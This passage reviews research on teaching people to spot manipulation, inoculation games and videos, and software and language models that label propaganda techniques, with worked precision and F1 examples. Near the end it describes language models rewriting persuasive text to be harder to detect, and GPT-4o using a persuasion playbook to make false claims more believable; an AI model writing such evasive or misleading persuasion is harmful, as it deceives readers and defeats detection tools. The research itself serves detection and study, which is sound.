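The experiments give boyd limited support. Short tips lowered belief in accurate news in two of the three surveys by Guess and colleagues, and Lyons and colleagues found the same with cancer news. In the American tips survey and in Bihar, however, researchers could no longer detect this drop at follow-up. A Hungarian experiment, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* (2024), found better discernment after four weeks and no change in belief in real political news, though the gain was clear only for pro-government stories.

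Still, boyd was worried about trust in institutions, and most of these researchers asked about individual news stories. The Bihar follow-up comes closest to testing her claim. Four months after the course, students who had taken it were more distrustful of unreliable sources than the English group. They also trusted reliable sources slightly less, though that difference may be due to chance. Trust was far from collapsing, but the course seems to have been better at teaching students which sources to distrust than which to trust. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what years of such lessons would do.

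Her question about authority also applies to Bihar. Because the researchers were working with the government, they could not ask students directly about party loyalty, and they kept politics out of the lessons. Stanford Social Innovation Review also raises the problem of persuading governments to adopt the course when politicians themselves may benefit from misinformation. A government that did adopt it could also choose the examples.

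### How a course differs from an automatic label

A reader can take in a technique label in a second, compared with six hours of teaching in the Bihar course, but someone who uses a labelling tool every day might see thousands of labels in a year, so their total exposure could be greater. In Bihar, students who attended only one class showed no benefit. This is weak evidence that longer teaching works better, because keener students probably attended more classes.

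Practice may matter more than time. The students had to judge claims themselves, discuss them at home and then take the tests without help. If software marks an appeal to fear before the reader has thought about the passage, she doesn't have to recognize it herself. A designer could make her guess first, but this would make the tool slower and more annoying.

A teacher can also notice when a class starts to dismiss everything, and bring in a reliable article the next day. Badrinathan and her colleagues plan to compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools, which may show how much the teaching method contributes.

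Software that examines only the wording of an article would miss the most useful fact about minimumwage.com, which is its undisclosed connection with Berman and Company. A tool could find and display the sponsor, but that would be a source label, and the tool's designers would have to decide whether to rely on SourceWatch, Wikipedia or the organisation's description of itself.

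## Inoculation against manipulation techniques

The course in Bihar took four months. Other researchers have tried to teach people about manipulation in a few minutes, with a browser game or a short video. Most of them draw on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s.

McGuire compared persuasion to a virus. A vaccine uses a weakened virus to prepare the body's defences against the real one, and he thought a weakened argument against a belief could similarly prepare people to defend it. He studied this with college students, using "cultural truisms", beliefs that almost everyone holds but rarely hears attacked, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People have little practice defending such beliefs, so a confident critic may easily shake them.

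According to *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, an inoculation has two parts, a warning that someone is going to attack a belief and a weak version of the attack with its refutation. For example, a student might read that critics of tooth-brushing will soon try to change her mind, that one of them says brushing wears away the enamel, and that a soft brush does very little damage. When she later meets a more forceful critic, she has one reply ready and a reason to look for others.

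The forewarning is meant to make people feel threatened, which is supposed to set inoculation apart from ordinary teaching. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (2026), people need to feel enough threat to start preparing a defence, but more threat beyond that does not necessarily bring more resistance. Not every experiment supports this account. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* describes a five-day game that made players better at recognising misinformation. The improvement was partly explained by their knowledge of how persuaders work, but not by perceived threat. If that is typical, inoculation is closer to a lesson about persuasion than its name suggests. In his newsletter *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford mentions an unkind version of this criticism, which is that inoculation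 theory lets psychologists "re-brand media literacy" and publish on it without citing educational research.

McGuire's students learned to defend one belief at a time, so the experimenter had to know which arguments they would face. In the late 2010s, researchers began to teach manipulation techniques instead, because the same few techniques turn up in false stories about vaccines, elections and the climate. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis had chosen its seven devices for much the same reason. A lesson on techniques applies to more topics, but it lacks the facts that McGuire's refutations supplied.

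### Playing the propagandist

In Bad News, a free browser game, players spread misinformation on a Twitter-like site, choosing what to post to gain followers and credibility. The game rewards them for using six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling to provoke outrage. More than a million people have played it, according to *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025). Students in the 1930s did something similar when they wrote speeches full of propaganda devices.

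In the first evaluation, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of headlines before and after the game, and they rated misleading headlines 0.52 standard deviations lower afterwards. Psychologists call this measure Cohen's *d* and conventionally treat 0.2 as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one. That first study had no comparison group. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, then ran a randomised trial with 198 people, some of whom played Tetris instead, and found an effect of 0.60.

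### Five short videos

Videos reach people who would not play a game. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes five animated videos, each about 90 seconds long, that the researchers worked on with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each video warned viewers about a manipulation technique, explained it and showed a harmless, funny example. The video on incoherent arguments used a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

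More than 1,000 Americans took part in the test of each video. A random half watched it, and the rest watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative version and a neutral one, and participants saw one of the two at random. They said whether the post used the technique, whether it was trustworthy and whether they would share it. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each video widened the difference between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts.

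| Video | Recognising the technique | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On average, the effect on trust was less than half the effect on recognition, and the effect on sharing was about a third. A repeat of the emotional-language test a year later found larger effects in the same order, at 0.67 for recognition, 0.44 for trust and 0.34 for sharing. The pupil who labelled the bishop's testimonial correctly and still moved towards supporting a curfew would fit this pattern.

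Roozenbeek and colleagues call all these differences "discernment", but they don't mean the difference in belief between true and false statements, since their manipulative posts were not necessarily false. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) also chose the test posts in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* for the technique they used, not for whether they were true. In the video experiments, a viewer who came to distrust an accurate post because of its emotional wording would count as a success, even though she would be worse informed.

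The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where nearly a million people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of these viewers saw one test question asking them to name the technique in a headline such as "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." They answered correctly about 5 percent more often than similar users who had not seen a video. The researchers had set a smallest effect of interest in advance, and this result fell slightly below it. The video on false dichotomies did better than the one on emotional language, which made no detectable difference to how people classified a heartwarming headline about an airline.

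A view cost about five cents, so each additional correct answer cost roughly a dollar at best. That is cheap, but nobody knows how many of those answers reflected better judgement, because the test included no statements free of manipulation, as Higham and colleagues pointed out in their criticism.

People answering test questions are also prompted to look for manipulation, as they wouldn't be in a news feed. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept that inoculation helps people recognise a technique when an experimenter asks about it. They tested whether people would also notice emotional manipulation unprompted and engage with it less, and as the title indicates, the effect was limited. Menzner and Leidner (2026), reviewing this research in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, likewise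 write that the strongest effects are on recognition, which does not automatically lead to resistance. In this respect the evidence looks much as it did after the classroom experiments of the 1930s and 1940s, although the new samples are far larger.

### Better judgement or more doubt?

Most studies of the game Bad News compared average ratings, which mix better judgement with greater suspicion. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed data from five papers about Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19, using signal detection theory to separate changes in sensitivity (better judgement) from changes in the criterion (greater suspicion).

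Sensitivity rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played one of the games and by 0.09 among people who played Tetris or did nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the players' criterion became stricter by 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 in the comparison groups, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the trial with 198 people, players' ratings of misleading headlines fell by 0.60, but their sensitivity improved by only 0.09, while their criterion rose by 0.47. Most of the apparent protection was probably general scepticism, as in training B.

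The large first evaluation found some gain in sensitivity, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute it to the choice of test headlines. The true headlines were famous news stories that players already trusted almost completely, while the researchers had made up the false ones. Greater suspicion could therefore lower trust in the false headlines much more than in the true ones, which looked like better judgement.

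In an Indian study with 1,002 participants, sensitivity rose by 0.45 standard deviations after people played Bad News. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no detectable improvement in sensitivity and no overall change in the criterion. This weakens the original result but does not settle whether the game improves sensitivity, because each test contained only two true headlines and the sample was too small to detect a slight gain.

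Inoculation researchers have replied with more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied the critics' method to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical overall.

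Stafford admires the analysis and says it moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He hesitates because all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' extended group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more of them does not correct it. He also points to an independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues (2024), in which participants became more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones.

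*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reached the opposite conclusion from a similar amount of data. It pools the individual answers of 30,530 people in 30 experiments, also using signal detection theory, and finds that inoculation did not improve people's ability to tell misinformation from real news. An earlier review by Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, had reported better discernment. But Seabrooke and colleagues note that, in the studies this review shares with the 2023 reanalysis, people seem to have found real news less credible too.

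Since both sides now use the same method, their disagreement probably comes from which experiments they include and which headlines those experiments use. If every false headline in a test uses emotional language and no true headline does, anyone who learns to spot emotional language will get better at telling them apart. The same lesson helps much less with a newspaper, where a true headline may also be emotional, such as "Six workers die as bridge collapses". Seabrooke and colleagues cite research showing that reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in a highly polarised way, so polarisation, one of the techniques in Bad News, does not reliably mark a story as false. They also note that the game teaches players to spot misinformation but gives them hardly any practice in recognising accurate news.

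That second fault may be easier to repair. Inoculation researchers have added exercises after the game to give players feedback on their answers, and these improved discernment mainly by helping players recognise real news. Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains negligible, but the approach makes sense, and students of the seven devices could also have benefited from practising on speeches that deserved belief.

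The case against the videos is weaker because the 2023 reanalysis covered only the two games. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three new videos with 1,583 people in *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*. All three made viewers better at detecting manipulative content without changing how they saw other content. Only the video about polarisation clearly widened the gap between viewers' ratings of manipulative and other content, perhaps because a difference between two noisy ratings is harder to detect than a change in one. So there is fairly good evidence that a short video helps people notice a technique without making them see it everywhere, but much less evidence that it helps them work out what is true.

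### How long the effects last

In most of these studies, people took the test right after the lesson. The YouTube viewers typically answered about 18 hours after seeing a video, and that study could not follow them for longer. Maertens and colleagues reported in 2021 that the effect of Bad News became negligible after nine weeks, unless they tested participants repeatedly in between. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, players' extra scepticism had also disappeared by then. A single session of the game therefore seems unlikely to do lasting good or harm.

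Repetition helps the effects of inoculation last. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden report that they last up to 13 weeks when people receive boosters. In newer experiments, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that resistance depended on how well people remembered the original training, and that reminders aimed at memory made the resistance last longer. Neuroscience News reports that texts, videos and games all worked. The role of memory fits the old classroom intuition about repetition better than it fits the comparison with vaccines, which work whether or not people remember getting them.

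### A playbook from 214,646 fact-checks

The researchers who designed Bad News and the videos chose the techniques themselves, as Clyde Miller had chosen his seven devices. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started instead from misinformation that had circulated, using 214,646 claims in 51 languages that 236 organisations had fact-checked between January 2019 and April 2024. The language model GPT-4o listed up to five persuasive tactics in each claim, which produced about 28,000 different descriptions. Two researchers merged these into 48 strategies and then into 13 groups.

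Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 percent of the claims. Manipulated information came next at 34 percent, followed by appeals to fear (30), consistency with earlier commitments (27), what other people do or think (21), hidden information (18), fabricated information (12), vivid imagery (11), group identity (7), conspiracy theories (6), scarcity (5) and likeable messengers (5). Appeals to authority are close to Miller's testimonial, appeals to what other people do or think are his band wagon, and hidden information is his card stacking.

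The study measures how techniques combine, which the Institute never did. In all 15 languages with enough claims to check, conspiracy theories appeared with fear and with fabricated information more often than chance would predict. Authority and emotion often appeared together too, but only because both are so common.

These figures are of limited use as warning signs because they describe the claims that fact-checkers examine, which are mostly false. Only 4.3 percent were rated true. To know whether an appeal to authority is a reason for doubt, a reader would also need to know how often it appears in true claims.

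Guo and colleagues turned the results into a briefing and tested it on 749 American adults in July 2026, randomly assigning them to five groups. One group read nothing beforehand, and another read an accuracy prompt, a request to consider whether each claim was accurate. A third learned about the 13 strategies, including how common they were and which tended to appear together, and practised on three claims with feedback. A fourth read only a short reminder that using a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false. The last group got the full briefing, which combined the strategies with the reminder.

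Each participant then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven were true and came from news outlets and official sources. The other 13 were false claims that GPT-4o had written about the same events, such as the 2024 bridge collapse in Baltimore. The main measure, discernment, was calculated from the average ratings.

Discernment was 0.23 points higher with the full briefing than with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .39 after correction for several tests), and the plausible range ran from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.58. Belief in true claims averaged 5.08 in both conditions, while belief in false claims fell from 3.03 with no briefing to 2.80 with the full one. The study therefore found no sign that the briefing made people more sceptical in general, and it was large enough to rule out more than a small drop in belief in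 true claims.

The result looks better for claims on topics that participants said they had known little about. The full briefing raised discernment on these claims by 0.42 points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.80, compared with only 0.04 points on familiar topics. Guo and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, and they found strong statistical evidence that the briefings' effects depended on familiarity (*p* = .0004). Their explanation is that people who don't know the facts can't judge a claim directly, so they rely more on how it is presented.

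That is plausible but uncertain, for several reasons. Participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers. About 15 percent of people in the two groups that learned the strategies dropped out, compared with 8 percent in the others, so those who stayed may have been more patient. Those groups also spent longer on the study. If the strategies helped, participants still rarely mentioned them when explaining their ratings of false claims. In the full-briefing group, 4.1 percent of these explanations named a taught strategy, compared with 1.3 percent in the group without a briefing.

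The researchers also gave the same briefings to language models. They told GPT-4o-mini to answer as 50 different American adults, using profiles from a real survey. Its discernment rose by 1.29 points with the full briefing, more than five times the average gain among actual American adults. A company that tested its labels only on simulated readers could badly overestimate how much they help.

The playbook can also help people who write misinformation. When GPT-4o received information about the strategies and their combinations, the believability of its false claims to simulated readers rose from 2.68 to 2.94 on the same scale. The full briefing more than cancelled this increase, but the researchers chose not to test these claims on people. They share the strategy briefings only on request.

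### A persuasion strategy does not make a claim false

Pennycook and colleagues (2024) had already reported that inoculation against emotionally manipulative language improved discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt, and that the prompt did not work alone either. One likely reason is that people who have just learned to spot emotional language find it in true stories as well as false ones, and the prompt reminds them to consider whether a story is true.

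The reminder in the study by Guo and colleagues does this more directly. The version for people says that a strategy "tells you how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true", that true claims can also appeal to emotion or authority, and that readers should treat a strategy as one signal among others.

The table compares discernment under all five briefings to show what the reminder contributes. It covers people and two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model's figures exclude false claims where its output stated that it had some factual basis for judging them.

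| Briefing | People | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy prompt | 2.17 | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Reminder only | 1.96 | 0.41 | 1.29 |
| Strategies only | 2.15 | 1.30 | 0.44 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.28 | 1.66 | 1.96 |

Learning the strategies without the reminder cut Gemini's discernment in half, from 0.88 to 0.44, because its belief ratings for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its ratings for false claims stayed at 4.38. The model had apparently begun to treat persuasive wording as evidence of falsehood, mainly in claims that were true. With the reminder added, its discernment rose to 1.96. The chance that it ranked a true claim above a false one also fell, from about 68 to 60 percent, and then rose to 81 percent with the reminder, so the model had not merely changed how it used the rating scale.

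GPT-4o-mini showed no such harm. The strategies alone helped it a lot, and the reminder widened the gap further but hardly changed how well the model ranked the claims.

People showed no such harm either. Those who learned the strategies without the reminder rated true claims at 5.09 on average, about the same as everyone else. The reminder did not detectably help participants, whether they read it alone or with the strategies. Perhaps most adults already know that a true story can be frightening, or perhaps one screen of text before 20 claims was too little to matter.

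The evidence for putting such a reminder on a label is therefore suggestive at most. It comes from one of two small models, both well behind current models, and from the related finding about accuracy prompts. The models' reminder was also much longer than the human one. It told them to judge each claim's plausibility separately from its style, and to be sceptical only of claims that were both implausible and full of persuasion strategies. Those instructions may explain some of Gemini's recovery.

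Still, the reminder is true and easy for a designer to add. A label on the burglary sentence could read: "Appeal to fear. This describes how the sentence persuades, not whether it is true." Labeling it only "manipulative" makes Gemini's mistake more likely. The wording matters even more if a developer passes technique labels to a second model that recommends articles, because no reader would notice that frightening but accurate stories had started to disappear.

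## How software detects manipulation techniques and how often it errs

A reader who knows that a technique label describes only how a passage persuades can still be misled if the software picks the wrong technique or labels a sentence that uses none. The software learns from examples that people labeled by hand, so it can repeat their mistakes.

### From seven devices to 23 techniques

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, 451 news articles with 18 techniques marked in them. Many later detectors were trained on this corpus or its successors. The researchers based their list of techniques on older lists, including Clyde Miller's seven devices, a list of at least 24 by the philosopher Anthony Weston, and Wikipedia's 69.

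They kept a technique only if journalists use it and an annotator could recognise it from the article alone. That rule excluded card stacking, which an annotator could recognise only by comparing the article with outside sources. The list did include appeals to fear, so the sentence about burglary and the mayor now had a label.

The number of techniques has changed several times since. SemEval, a series of public contests for language software, cut the list to 14 in 2020. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) provided competitors with 536 articles containing 8,981 marked passages. The 2023 contest used 23 techniques in six groups and provided 26,663 training paragraphs in six languages, according to *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023). The table compares those 23 techniques with the devices of 1937, though some matches are loose.

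| Group | Techniques since 2023 | Closest devices of 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Name calling, guilt by association, doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation | Name calling |
| Justification | Appeals to authority, popularity, values, and fear or prejudice; flag-waving | Testimonial, band wagon, glittering generality, transfer |
| Simplification | Causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma | None |
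| Distraction | Straw man, red herring, whataboutism | Card stacking, in part |
| Call | Slogans, conversation killers, appeal to time | None |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language, exaggeration or minimisation, vagueness, repetition | Glittering generality, in part |

"Plain folks" has no successor, and "transfer" has shrunk back to the "flag waving" of Miller's early lists.

The lists are still growing. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, use 25 techniques, adding false equivalence and appeal to pity. Menzner and Leidner distinguish 38 types of bias. A longer list lets software describe texts more precisely but leaves it fewer examples of each technique to learn from. In the 2023 training data, loaded language made up 22 percent of the marked passages and name calling 16 percent. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion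 Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) excluded seven of the 23 techniques from its analysis because each made up less than 2 percent.

### How people mark the examples

For the 2019 corpus, two annotators read each article separately, highlighted every passage that used a technique, and labeled the technique. They then went through all the passages with a third person, the consolidator, and agreed on a final version. The work took 395 hours. Da San Martino and his colleagues hired professionals because learning 18 definitions takes time, and because untrained annotators in a trial tended to overlook propaganda they agreed with.

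The professionals did not agree much either. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called gamma, where 1 means two people marked the same passages with the same techniques and 0 means they did no better than chance. Before discussion, the two pairs of annotators scored 0.24 and 0.28. Each annotator's original marks scored between 0.39 and 0.74 against the final version produced after discussion, but these scores overstate agreement because the annotators had helped write that version.

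The annotators seldom disagreed about which technique a passage used. More often, one of them had missed it. Of the 11,122 passages that only one annotator had marked at first, 5,921 remained after discussion. Trained readers looking for propaganda had therefore missed thousands of passages that they or their colleagues later accepted. Some of a detector's apparent false positives may likewise be techniques that the annotators missed.

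Later projects, with clearer guidelines and more training, have done somewhat better. About 40 annotators marked the 2023 corpus, according to *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025). *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) reports an average overlap of 0.63 out of 1 between the passages that pairs of annotators marked in a corpus of Indian news. That check covered only 46 passages, some deliberately chosen because they were ambiguous.

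Piskorski and colleagues explain that some techniques are hard to judge because they depend on context. An annotator can notice an insult in a single sentence, but to recognise a straw man she has to remember what the opponent said several speeches earlier. Whataboutism also depends on context, because a change of subject in a parliamentary debate may be relevant. A tool that reads one sentence at a time lacks the information to judge either technique.

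### Training a classifier, or asking a language model

The 2019 detector used BERT, a language model Google had released the year before. BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the researchers' classifier calculated 19 scores, one for each of the 18 techniques and one for "none". During training, a program compared the classifier's choices with the annotators' labels in 293 articles and adjusted the model's numbers to reduce errors. The researchers used another 57 articles to decide when to stop training and 101 to test the result.

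A second classifier judged whole sentences. If it was confident that a sentence contained no manipulation technique, it reduced the scores for all the tokens in that sentence so that the detector marked nothing there. Adding this classifier made the detector slightly more accurate.

A developer can now skip the training and ask a general language model. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, gave models a whole article and asked "which of the 14 propaganda techniques are present". A second version of the prompt also asked for an explanation of each choice. With that version, GPT-4.1 found 95 percent of the techniques that annotators had recorded, up from 71 percent, but the share of its labels that were correct fell from 54 to 37 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results changed much less. A designer who wants an explanation for every label should therefore check whether asking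 for one produces extra labels.

Models also differ in how often they mark techniques. In tests for *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), a study of persuasion in everyday conversations with AI, GPT-5 mini marked techniques more often than expert annotators did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked them less often. A browser extension could therefore make the same text look more or less manipulative depending on which model it uses.

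If a model chooses a label first and explains it afterwards, the explanation may not be the reason for the choice. Afroz and colleagues therefore had a model write its reasoning first and then use it to mark passages. Over 25 rounds, the model rewrote its reasoning for each article after seeing examples of its reasoning about others. The program kept a new version only if the marked passages matched the annotators' better. However, reasoning that leads to a better match could still be wrong about why a passage persuades.

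### Six right labels and nine wrong ones

Suppose 10 of the 100 sentences in a newspaper article use a manipulation technique. A detector catches 60 percent of those 10 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 90. The reader sees 15 labels, of which 6 are right and 9 are wrong.

Precision is the share of labels that are right, here 6 of 15, or 40 percent. Recall is the share of real techniques that the detector catches, here 6 of 10, or 60 percent. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

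F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This detector's F1 score is 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1.00, or 0.48. The score does not count the 81 clean sentences that the detector did not flag.

Most of the labels are wrong even though the detector judges 87 of the 100 sentences correctly. Sentences without a technique are so much more common that mislabeling a small share of them produces more labels than correctly labeling a large share of the others. The next table shows results for the same detector on 1,000 sentences, changing only how many of them use a technique.

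| Sentences using a technique | Right labels | Wrong labels | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 86% | 0.71 |
| 280 | 168 | 72 | 70% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 0.48 |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% | 0.18 |

These proportions are realistic. Annotators found at least one technique in about half of the sentences in the Slavic corpus, which consists of parliamentary debates and social media posts on disputed subjects. The figure was 28 percent for the English news sentences in *ProBel*, a corpus from August 2026. A single technique such as flag-waving is much rarer, so a detector for it alone would be closer to the bottom row. A tool that performs well on war propaganda may therefore produce mostly wrong labels on a local newspaper's council reports.

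A stricter threshold can raise precision. Suppose the detector labels only the sentences it scores most confidently, so that it catches 3 of the 10 techniques in the original article and wrongly flags 2 of the 90 clean sentences. Precision rises to 60 percent, but the reader misses 7 techniques. The better setting depends on the user. A researcher collecting examples may want high recall and discard the mistakes, but someone reading the news has no annotators to tell her which labels are wrong.

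Tests that require a detector to mark the exact passage need a rule for scoring partial matches. In the sentence about the mayor, annotators might mark the 40-character passage "if she wins again no family will be safe" as an appeal to fear. If the detector marks only "no family will be safe", all 22 of those characters lie inside the right passage, so precision is 1. They cover 22 of the passage's 40 characters, so recall is 0.55 and F1 is 0.71. If the detector marks the whole passage but labels it "loaded language", the detector scores zero.

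Researchers also combine scores for different techniques in two ways. For micro-F1, they pool the labels for all techniques, so the common ones dominate. For macro-F1, they average the techniques' separate scores, so a technique with 5 examples counts as much as one with 500. A detector that handles common techniques such as loaded language well but fails on rare ones will have a much higher micro-F1 than macro-F1.

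### Current scores

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists that highlights sentences using any of the 23 techniques. The tool is part of a browser plugin with more than 140,000 users. Its technique detector has a micro-F1 of 0.42 and a macro-F1 of 0.24, averaged over nine languages, three of which were not in its training data. Users can move a slider to show only the labels with higher confidence scores. At a fact-checking conference, 72 people gave the whole assistant an average rating of 3.56 out of 5, which measures their satisfaction but not the accuracy of the labels.

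Language-model results from 2026 range from well below that score to well above it, mostly because the tasks differ. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 23 techniques, using short texts in English and Arabic. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) trained separate detectors for six common techniques. The table orders these results by how precise the answer had to be, but the scoring rules and texts also differ, so only large gaps mean much.

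| Source | Task | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Mark the passage and name one of 18 techniques | 0.23 |
| Afroz and colleagues, best method | The same kind of task on the 2020 corpus | 0.28 |
| Kmainasi and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mark the passage and name one of 23 techniques, in English | 0.22 |
| Kmainasi and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Name the techniques in an English sentence, from 23 | 0.25 to 0.28 |
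| Kmainasi and colleagues, best trained model | The same | 0.39 |
| Milner and colleagues | Name techniques from 23, in nine languages | 0.42 |
| Creanga and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Name the techniques anywhere in an article, from 14 | 0.64 |
| Jose and colleagues | Detect six common techniques, sentence by sentence | 0.82 |

Two rows in the table have higher scores than the browser assistant, but neither is evidence that language models have overtaken it. Gemini 2.5 Flash only had to report whether an article contained a technique such as an appeal to fear, which is much easier than finding the sentence that uses it. Almost every long article contains loaded language, so a model can score well on that technique by reporting it every time. Creanga and colleagues describe 0.64 as a macro score, but their scores for the 14 techniques average 0.52, so the 0.64 appears to be a micro score.

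Jose and colleagues made the task easier by leaving out most of the rare techniques. Their detectors' F1 score was 0.30 for finding the exact phrase that used a technique, but 0.82 for identifying whether a sentence contained it. They later dropped the detector for "doubt" because its results agreed too little with human judgments.

The closest comparison with the browser assistant is the naming task in *ProBel*. Both general models scored lower on it, and the best English result came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model trained on the task. A trained model reached 0.58 in Arabic, but the Arabic texts are so repetitive that naming the most common technique every time would score 0.47. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored below 0.47 in Arabic.

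Models can err often even when they only have to identify broad groups of techniques. When Piskorski and colleagues asked five language models which of the six broad groups each sentence belonged to, micro-F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.40. In *ProBel*, the main English and Arabic model scored 0.44 for loaded language in English, 0.12 for appeals to fear, and zero for 10 of the 11 rarest techniques.

Newer models may do better. But uncertain labels limit how well any model can score, because the test counts as errors any techniques that the model correctly found but the annotators missed. To measure how good the best detectors now are, researchers could show experts the disputed labels afterwards, without telling them which came from the software, and ask which ones they accept.

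### Persuasion that AI has made subtle

Nearly all the corpora consist of texts by people who were not trying to avoid a detector. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, Persuaficial, to test whether persuasion can be detected when a language model writes the text. The benchmark starts from 500 persuasive texts in each of six languages (slightly more in German), taken from news articles, diplomats' posts and a Reddit debating forum. Four models paraphrased each text, rewrote it to be more persuasive, rewrote it to be "more subtle and harder to detect", and wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary of it. This produced about 65,000 texts.

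Four language models classified each text as persuasive or not. In English, their F1 scores were almost the same for paraphrases as for the human originals. Scores were about 10 percent higher for texts written from a summary and 5 percent higher for intensified versions, perhaps because models exaggerate when asked to persuade. For subtle versions, scores were about 20 percent lower. The same pattern appeared in the other five languages.

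Some of that fall may be correct, since a text may become less manipulative when a model removes its loaded words. Annotators checked a sample of 400 English texts and nearly always agreed that they were persuasive and followed the instruction, but nobody measured whether the subtle versions still changed readers' minds. The study shows that a propagandist can easily make a text harder to detect, but not how much influence he would lose by doing so.

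Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, which also makes the scores look better than they would on ordinary news. A detector has fewer chances to make false positives when half of the texts are genuine cases, as in the top row of the table of 1,000 sentences.

### Rhetoric highlighting

In *Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a more ambitious tool than any of these detectors. It would work wherever people read or write, underlining minor problems faintly and using different colours for different kinds of manipulation. When readers hover over a passage, they would see a one-line explanation. They could click for the evidence or switch off whole categories.

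The proposal has five steps. Applied to the sentence about burglary and the mayor, they might go like this:

1. The software breaks the text into explicit and implied claims. The sentence states that burglary has doubled, and implies that the mayor is to blame and that her re-election would endanger every family.
2. It retrieves relevant passages from any works the text cites, along with background information such as police figures.
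3. Classifiers look for particular rhetorical problems, here an appeal to fear and perhaps causal oversimplification.
4. The software estimates how serious each problem is. A rise from two burglaries to four makes the warning more misleading than a rise from 2,000 to 4,000 would.
5. It decides which problems to show, taking account of how serious and how clear they are, and whether it has already marked the same thing several times.

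In the second step, the software could look for facts that the speaker omitted, which would restore what the 2019 corpus left out. The fourth and fifth steps are harder to test because the corpora record which technique a passage uses, but not how much it misleads anyone. Developers therefore have no comparable set of examples for teaching software to judge seriousness or for checking its judgements.

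In "write mode", the same software would help authors tighten their reasoning before publishing. Forethought also suggests a plugin that would warn a writer about ambiguous phrases and hedges that change the meaning of a claim. False positives do less harm here, because an author knows what she meant and can ignore a bad suggestion in private. But a propagandist could also use write mode to rewrite a passage until the highlights disappear, much as the models in Persuaficial made their texts subtler.

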